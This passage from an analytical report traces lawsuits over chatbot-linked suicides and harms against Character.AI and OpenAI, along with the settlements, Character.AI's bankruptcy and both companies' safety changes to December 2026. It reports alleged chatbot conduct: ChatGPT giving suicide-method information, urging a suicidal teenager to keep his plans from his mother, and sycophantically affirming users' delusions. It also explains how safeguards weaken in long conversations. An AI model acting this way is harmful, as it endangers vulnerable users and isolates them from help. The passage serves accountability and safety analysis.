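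Conway dismissed only one claim completely, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Under Florida law, this claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must target the plaintiff or take place in her presence. Setzer interacted with the characters only through his devices, and his mother was not present. Conway also rejected part of Garcia's claim that Google had profited unfairly from her son's data, and she let the founders challenge the court's authority over them again after 90 days of fact-finding. Garcia had already agreed to drop Alphabet.

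### What the company changed, and when

Character.AI had started work on safety before anyone sued. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024) summarised, on 23 October 2024, a post in which the company said it had invested heavily in safety over the previous six months. That puts the start of the work around April 2024, after Setzer's death but before his mother's suit. It is unclear whether the company knew of the death by then.

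Character.AI announced its first changes in the same post, just as Garcia's suit became public. A pop-up would now direct users to a suicide prevention line if the app detected words related to suicide or self-harm. The company also promised to get better at detecting and removing inappropriate content, especially for minors. It offered condolences to the family on social media and said it took users' safety very seriously, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

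Character.AI could hardly have built these features in a day. Either the work was already well under way or the company knew the suit was coming, so the suit explains the timing of the announcement better than the changes themselves. Chai Research had promised a similar message about a year and a half earlier, after the death in Belgium.

The second set of safety features came on 12 December 2024, in the same week as news of the Texas suit. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that teenagers would now use a separate model designed to steer away from sensitive or suggestive content. In a post quoted by RetailWire, the company said it had been developing the teen model "in the past month", so work began in about mid-November, some weeks after Garcia sued and before the Texas families did. The Texas suit therefore can't have prompted the project.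 The dates point to Garcia's suit as the cause, but the company did not say so.

Minors could avoid the separate model by lying about their age. Users had to be at least 13 to open an account, but they reported their own ages, a company spokesperson told CBS News. The site had tools to stop people who failed the age check from trying again, but those tools would not stop a child who claimed to be an adult the first time.

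In March 2025 the company introduced Parental Insights, a weekly report for parents. According to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), it listed a child's average daily time on the app, the characters the child talked to most and the time spent with each, but did not include the conversations. Setzer's parents knew nothing about the nature of the app, according to the complaint. Such a report might have shown them how much time he spent with one character, but not what he discussed with it. The company had already promised more parental controls in its December post, so the feature was probably part of the same response to the first two suits. No inquiry or new law clearly prompted it.

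Character.AI made its biggest change more than a year after Garcia sued. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over time, according to Fortune. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, says the ban took effect on 25 November. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters and read their old conversations.

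To enforce the ban, the company introduced age assurance, which means determining or estimating whether a user is a minor. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reported that the company planned to use people's conversations, their activity on the platform and information from connected social media accounts. Child safety advocates welcomed the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also described doubts about the age checks. Researchers and journalists later tested the checks.

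Several events in the seven weeks before the announcement could have influenced it:

- On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that included Character.AI.
- In mid-September the Colorado and New York families sued, and Garcia testified to the Senate.
- On 13 October California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, which Garcia had supported.
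- On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

The Senate bill came only a day before Character.AI announced its policy, too late to have prompted it, although the company may have known the bill was coming. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors went further than the California law required.

The company's own explanation for the ban points to regulators more than to the lawsuits. In a post quoted by Smalley, a reporter for The Record, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism pointed out that the post mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, declined to comment on the suits. In an interview with Mashable that CCStartup republished, he denied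 that the company was responding to specific safety concerns and called the ban "the right thing to do" given the unanswered questions about long-term effects.

The company's silence about the lawsuits is weak evidence that they didn't matter. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective, but a company that publicly attributes the measure to a child's death may make its position harder to defend. A defendant's lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing about the suits, whether or not they prompted the change.

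The lawsuits probably contributed to the ban, partly by attracting press coverage and helping to bring about the congressional hearings and federal scrutiny the company faced in 2025. It is hard to say how much of the ban was due directly to the suits and how much to the regulators, and even people inside the company would have had difficulty separating the two.

The speed of each correction also depended on how much the company had to give up. The pop-up was ready when Garcia's suit became public, and the teen model followed within two months. The ban, which removed the app's main feature for an entire age group, took effect thirteen months after the suit and almost 21 months after Setzer's death. Even so, it affected a limited part of the app's audience. Fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users said they were minors, though the true share may have been higher, since some children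 presumably lied about their age.

### The January 2026 settlements

On 7 January 2026, Garcia and the defendants told the court they had agreed to settle. ABC 17 News reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google also settled four other cases in Texas, Colorado and New York. The terms are confidential, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*, so the public doesn't know how much the families received, who paid, or whether the companies promised further changes.

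These agreements were "in principle" (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026) and still needed final terms and court approval (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). Conway dismissed Garcia's case the same day. She gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

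That period ended in early April. None of the parties appears to have announced a final agreement, but there is no sign that Garcia reopened her case. In November Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, described the suits as settled. The settlements are therefore probably final.

Almost a week after the court filings, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center said in a joint statement that they would continue working together to promote young people's safety. The statement gave outsiders no way to check what either side had agreed to do.

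The settlement spared the families a trial and years of appeals, but it left the main legal questions unanswered. Conway's ruling let the case continue but does not bind other judges, who may still decide that a chatbot is a service or that its output is protected speech. No jury decided whether the app contributed to Setzer's death, and no court found any of the defendants at fault.

A trial in Garcia's case could also have shown the public what Character.AI and Google knew about the risks to children, and when, much as internal documents did in the tobacco litigation. The next family to sue can cite Conway's reasoning but may have to fight for the same documents again.

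Later plaintiffs may also recover less money, because Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits were probably not the main cause, since *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) described a company that was still losing a great deal of money on its product. The bankruptcy shows why it mattered that Garcia had also sued Google, which can pay large claims.

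Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in March 2023 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In December 2026, a little-known investment vehicle won the auction for the app with a bid of just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. A judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). Other private suits against the company were still open that month (The News International, 2026, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*).

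The sale also makes the ban's future less certain. In the company's post *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), its new chief executive, Colin Adams, said the buyer was committed to upholding its safety standards. But Character.AI adopted the ban as company policy, and nothing made public in the five settled cases would stop a new owner from reversing it.

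## The ChatGPT lawsuits: Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that joined it

The Character.AI settlements left open whether a chatbot's maker is liable when a user dies by suicide, and most of the cases that could resolve it are now against OpenAI. The first concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, four and a half months later.

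### What the Raines alleged

The family's complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), describes a boy who began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it about anxiety and loneliness by late autumn. It alleges that by March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death.

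The chat logs are unusually detailed evidence. Lawyers for smokers had to reconstruct decades of smoking from people's memories, whereas the Raines can show ChatGPT's messages to their son, often timed to the minute.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, sometimes after resisting and offering crisis resources. He told it about four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. When he was considering whether to confide in his mother, ChatGPT replied that it would be wise not to for now. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep it between them.

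The Raines made seven claims. Four allege design defects and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Only negligence requires proof that the company was careless. The fifth accuses OpenAI of unlawful and unfair business practices, partly because California makes it a crime to deliberately encourage a suicide. The other two are a wrongful death claim, for the parents' own losses, and a survival action, for claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

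The parents also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Besides money, they asked for a court order requiring age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, alerts to parents, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Like Garcia, the Raines blamed the product's design, including its memory for personal details, its human mannerisms and its sycophancy. Citing press reports, they also alleged that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week so it could launch GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event.

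Some of the family's best evidence on testing comes from OpenAI. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with single harmful requests, the model scored 100% in the category covering instructions for self-harm. In a test with longer conversations, whose results OpenAI published in August 2025, it scored 73.5%. The family infers in its complaint that OpenAI had tested the model's safety almost entirely with single requests. The scores suggest that such tests missed a serious weakness, but they don't show whether anyone at the company knew about it when the model launched.

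The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That quotation is less useful to the family because OpenAI was describing the faulty April 2025 update, which it finished releasing two weeks after Adam died.

### The flagged messages

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Adam sent for signs of self-harm and other prohibited content. It says the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Even so, the family says, OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. The complaint contrasts this with ChatGPT's refusal to provide the text of copyrighted books.

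If OpenAI's systems recorded these warnings at the time, the family has a much stronger case that the company knew of the danger. But the lawyers don't explain in the complaint how they obtained the scores before discovery. OpenAI makes its moderation tool available to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run the messages through it themselves. In that case the scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected.

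The software also made at least one serious mistake. According to the family, it gave a self-harm score of zero to the last image Adam sent, hours before he died.

False alarms are a problem too. The complaint cites OpenAI's figure of up to 99.8% accuracy for detecting self-harm content. Suppose that one message in 1,000 reveals a real risk and that the software classifies 99.8% of both risky and harmless messages correctly. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 998 and wrongly flag 1,998, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false. A company could therefore reasonably hesitate to act on a single flag, but ignoring hundreds of flags from one account would be much harder to justify.

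### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Carrier Management (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that for several years before he used it, he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The complaint supports this, quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

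OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, in the days and weeks before he died.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. The company's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and forbid all users from bypassing its safeguards or using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, as Lawler reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*. The terms also tell users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*. Finally, the company argued that Section 230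 barred the family's claims.

In a blog post the same day, OpenAI said the complaint had quoted selectively from chats that needed more context. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports that the company gave the court the fuller record under seal, so the public cannot compare the two versions. The objection has some basis, because the complaint uses ellipses in many of its quotations and in one exchange replaces ChatGPT's reply with a bracketed note saying that it resisted and provided crisis resources.

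The misuse defence seems weaker than the others. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm does little to protect someone who is suicidal, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16, and that he got past one refusal with a pretext the chatbot had suggested.

### How each side would argue causation

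The complaint alleges that the design defects were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. This is California's usual test for causation, and it doesn't require the defects to be the only cause. Evidence that Adam was suicidal before he used ChatGPT therefore doesn't defeat the claim, but OpenAI could use it to argue that he would have died anyway. The company could add that the chatbot repeatedly urged him to get help and that the people he turned to did not prevent his death. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold others liable for a suicide, often treating it as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation.

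The family can point out that the four attempts described in the complaint all came after Adam had been using ChatGPT for months, and that his use increased as his condition worsened. But worsening depression could well have led him to spend more time with the chatbot. Doll and Hill did not face this problem, because lung cancer could not have made their patients smoke.

ChatGPT's replies are better evidence than the timing. If ChatGPT discouraged a suicidal boy from talking to his mother, a jury could identify a moment when a different reply might have saved him.

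OpenAI can present ChatGPT's 100 or more directions to seek help as evidence that its safeguards worked, while the family can argue that they show ChatGPT detected the danger and continued anyway. According to the complaint, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Neither count resolves much of the dispute. A jury would have to read the conversations, because a direction to call a helpline is worth less if the next message undermines it.

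Even if the family proves causation, a California jury can reduce damages by the share of fault it assigns to the injured person. The jury in Rose Cipollone's tobacco case put most of the blame on her, but jurors would probably be more reluctant to blame a 16-year-old in a mental-health crisis.

### Adults and delusions

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California state courts, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

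The lawyers' later petition, published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026), summarises the cases. The four who died were Zane Shamblin, 23; Amaurie Lacey, 17; Joe Ceccanti, 48; and Joshua Enneking. Three people sued over their own injuries: Allan Brooks, 48; Hannah Madden, 32; and Jacob Irwin, 30. All three say ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder, and Madden and Irwin say it also made them suicidal.

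Parental controls could not have protected the six adults. Their cases therefore focus more on the model's behavior, especially its sycophancy, since a chatbot that agrees with everything could reinforce a delusion. The survivors can also testify and undergo medical examinations. But the petition's term for their condition, "AI-related delusional disorder", is not an established diagnosis, and people can develop delusions without a chatbot. Their lawyers will have to show that ChatGPT created or worsened the delusions and was not merely where the plaintiffs expressed them.

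### The Soelberg and Adams deaths

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleged that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother.

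Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. Its lawyers, Hagens Berman, say that he spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT in the months before the deaths and that GPT-4o repeatedly affirmed his delusions.

The two estates are in different legal positions. Soelberg's has to explain why a company should pay for harm to a man who killed someone. Adams was not using the chatbot, so OpenAI can hardly argue that she broke its terms or accepted the risk. But her estate has to show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not a party to the conversation.

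OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit because of the overlapping state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, as The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The *Colorado River* doctrine allows a federal court to step aside for a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg found that the state case would not resolve all of the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling lets both cases proceed but doesn't address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

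### One judge for the California cases

In November 2025 the seven new plaintiffs asked for a coordinated proceeding that would include their cases and the Raines'. This California procedure puts similar lawsuits from different courts before one judge, who can manage both trial preparation and the trials. Each case remains separate, but the judge can settle shared legal questions once, and witnesses don't have to give the same evidence in every case.

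OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy approved it on 3 February 2026 and paused the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. During the pause, neither side could file discovery motions or continue disputing whether the claims were legally valid. Murphy's order does not give the Raines' reasons for opposing coordination, but as the first family to sue, they had the most to lose by waiting for the other cases.

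Coordination could still help the families later, because sharing documents and costs would make them harder to outspend than the smokers who sued tobacco companies one at a time. By the petition's estimate, preparing the original eight cases would require questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and reviewing terabytes of records.

Reports differ on whether the proceeding, officially JCCP 5431, began with ten cases or twelve. The twelve listed in Murphy's order are the eight from the petition and four later suits, including the one from Adams's estate. The Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, then agreed to coordinate "an initial batch of 10 actions", according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). It is unclear why two cases were missing, but "initial" suggests that the council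 expected to add more.

The number of lawsuits grew quickly. At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said the roughly two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The article added that the litigation could last for years.

### Newer suits, and other kinds of harm

Several of the 2026 suits concern harms other than suicide and delusions:

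- In April, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence but did not tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported.
- In May, a college student's family blamed his fatal overdose on ChatGPT's advice about combining drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).
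- In late October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

In a separate suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge cases if its staff or software had already flagged the account.

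Courts can act much faster when a plaintiff asks for a narrow order. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Within about a week, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, Bloomberg Law reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order preserved a correction the company had already made.

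Bernard and Hendrix report that five more private complaints came in one week in October, alongside the eight state suits. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which had helped bring Garcia's case, announced three new suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT about ancient philosophy had convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

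The family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. He died almost eight months after the Raines sued, and five months after OpenAI cited new safeguards in responding to their case. If the allegations are true, those safeguards did not protect him.

### What the courts have yet to decide

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. California courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service, even for social media. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in 2023 one state judge dismissed a design claim after finding Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge examined platforms' features one by one. Even if OpenAI won this argument, the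 cases could continue. In California's coordinated litigation over social media, another judge ruled that the platforms weren't products but let a negligence claim continue. The Raines also made negligence claims, but they would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Whether Section 230 protects OpenAI depends largely on how the plaintiffs present their claims. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, notes that claims treating a service as a publisher still face strong defences, while some claims about safety features and design have gone ahead. The Raines' claim about missing age checks is clearly about design, but their most powerful evidence is what ChatGPT wrote. To use Section 230 against claims based on that text, OpenAI would have to argue that words its own model composed were someone else's information, which seems difficult.

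The free-speech question is just as unsettled, because the Florida ruling in Garcia's case does not bind California courts. The Florida judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants seek an early appeal, and the settlement then ruled out a later one.

Plaintiffs may also need to show that a safer design was possible. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that developers cannot explain precisely why a model chooses particular words. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a faulty line of code, as one might with ordinary software. But most of the Raines' proposals, such as age checks, alerts and automatic cut-offs, could work without anyone understanding how the model chooses its words.

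These features have drawbacks, which matter because one of California's two tests for a design defect compares a design's risks with its benefits. Ending a conversation could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and some teenagers might hide their feelings if they knew the software would alert their parents. Under the other test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test looks easier for the Raines to meet, since few parents would expect a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with their child.

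### The position in December 2026

By 1 December 2026 the coordinated proceeding had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). None appears to have led to a settlement, a verdict or a ruling on whether the claims are legally valid, and no trial date seems to have been announced.

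The Raines' case has lasted more than fifteen months, longer than Garcia's took from complaint to settlement. The pause in February and the work of organising dozens of cases caused part of the delay. OpenAI also has far more money than Character Technologies had, so it can better afford to keep fighting. But it changed ChatGPT before any ruling, and it eventually withdrew GPT-4o.

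## GPT-4o: how OpenAI changed and then withdrew the model

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT 21 months later, on 13 February 2026. It updated the model several times in between, and could not always say how an update would change the model's behaviour. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the latest version, but that describing how its replies differed was still "an ongoing area of research".

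### The April 2025 update

OpenAI expected the update of 25 April 2025 to be fairly subtle. In the release notes, it promised that the model would be more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes. But the updated model was sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes in the update, which also involved memory and more recent data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

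An extra reward can do this because OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.6 points higher overall. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody decided to reward it.

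In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one reply, but it doesn't show much about how months of similar replies might affect them.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm people who use it as intended. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to that process and said it would treat faults in a model's personality as a reason to block a release. In June 2025, it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

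OpenAI reversed the April update four months before the Raines sued. No court or regulator had to force the change, because the fault appeared across the whole service within days and the previous version was ready to use.

But the previous version may also have had serious faults. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. OpenAI's release notes list no changes to GPT-4o between 27 March and 25 April, so the company probably restored the version he used in the last two weeks of his life.

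### Users reverse the first withdrawal

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. It also promised that ChatGPT would soon help people think through major personal decisions instead of telling them what to do.

Three days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic and less likely to encourage emotional reliance, so the switch should have reduced some of the risk. But safety doesn't seem to have been the main reason for removing the older model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that one goal was to spare people a confusing menu of models, since GPT-5 would choose between faster and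 slower ones automatically.

Users had no time to prepare, and their old GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5. The loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint when OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit. Willison quotes one user who relied on it for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 too different. On 8 August, a day after the launch, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could select it, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

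OpenAI had therefore admitted a model's failings, replaced it and restored it, all within eight days. It later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Altman wrote on 11 August that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies. *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (Tom's Guide, 2025) reported that this made him uneasy.

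The protest fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people are more eager to return to sycophantic models. Customers who like a product's fault may object when the company fixes it, and the company has a financial reason to listen to them if they pay. The subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back probably included some of the people most attached to it, who may also have been among those most at risk.

Their objections still had some merit. Many people used the model for harmless creative work. Willison, citing the professor Casey Fiesler, also noted that people who relied on ChatGPT for life advice could be hurt by losing the model without warning. A gradual withdrawal with support might have been safer than removing the model overnight or restoring it for another six months.

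### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

The Raines sued two weeks after GPT-4o returned. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages.

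OpenAI didn't explain the mechanism in detail, but the way language models work suggests several causes. Safety training makes harmful replies less likely by adjusting the same internal numbers that produce all the model's other text, rather than by adding separate rules to be checked before each reply. Each time the user writes, the model generates its next reply from the text of the conversation so far. Early on, that text is short and training has the most influence on the reply. After hundreds of messages, the conversation supplies a strong pattern of tone, intimacy and shared assumptions, which the model tends to continue. The model's own earlier replies are part of that pattern, so one harmful reply can make another more likely.

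A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. A mention of suicide from much earlier in a conversation may be a tiny part of that text or no longer in it, so it may not affect the model's reply.

Longer conversations would carry more risk even if the safeguards never weakened. If each risky message had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one such reply would be about 2% over 20 risky messages and about 39% over 500.

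ChatGPT also has separate software, called classifiers, that looks for dangerous content and can block a reply. OpenAI said these classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a related problem in which a request looks ordinary on its own but means something different after earlier signs of distress. A filter that checked only the latest message would miss those signs, but treating every ambiguous question as dangerous would make ChatGPT much less useful.

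Failures in long conversations are much harder to fix than a bad update. OpenAI couldn't restore an earlier version because none was known to be reliable in such conversations. It had to create realistic long conversations, decide what a good reply would be at each point, and retrain its models without making them overcautious. The failures were also harder to notice. Millions of people could see that the April update flattered them, but a failure after hundreds of private messages might be visible only to a person in crisis, who was unlikely to report it.

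### What OpenAI changed after the suit

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the Raines sued, previewed the company's plans for the next 120 days. One was to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests suggested that reasoning models followed safety rules more consistently. The switch would be made by ChatGPT's existing router, software that already sent some conversations to a reasoning model and others to a quicker chat model.

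Routing was in use by 3 October, when OpenAI began releasing a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, its quicker model. The company said this version handled distress as well as the reasoning model did, so the router could send people there for a faster reply. The Decoder, a technology news site, called the system a "safety router". It let OpenAI keep GPT-4o available while bypassing it in some of the conversations where it was most likely to do harm, provided the software recognised the distress.

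The retraining covered suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each area, then trained the model to follow them. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the chatbot's replies. In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The retrained model acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do that, and encourages him to talk to someone he trusts or a professional.

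OpenAI made these improvements to GPT-5. OpenAI's release notes list no retraining of GPT-4o after the April rollback, although the company said at the time that it was working on more improvements. Subscribers who stayed with GPT-4o apparently had to rely on routing for much of the benefit.

The new protections for teenagers began with parental controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the suit. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager link their accounts, which automatically reduces the teenager's exposure to content such as violent or romantic roleplay. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off its memory, but cannot read the conversations. When software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case and alerts the parent if there are signs of acute distress.

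These controls require the teenager's cooperation, because the parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The teenager can unlink them later, although the parent will be notified. A child who was hiding his use of ChatGPT, or whose parents thought he used it only for homework, could easily be left without these controls.

Age prediction partly addressed this gap. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, published on 20 January 2026, explains that a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking company. But a teenager misclassified as an adult gets no extra protection, and age prediction by itself doesn't alert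 parents when a child is in danger.

Adults got a comparable alert on 7 May 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Trusted Contact. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Staff then review the case and may send the contact a short message, without any transcript. OpenAI said in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that it aimed to complete these reviews in under an hour. The feature might have helped some of the adults whose families are suing, but only if they had chosen someone before the crisis.

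A week later OpenAI announced a change aimed at risks that build up over time. When a conversation raises a serious safety concern, a specialised model writes a short factual summary that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. It had said on the day of the Raine suit that it was researching safety across several conversations, so the correction took almost nine months from public acknowledgement to announcement.

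In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate version of the service for teenagers. The company was facing a series of lawsuits over harm to young people at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

### How much the suit explains

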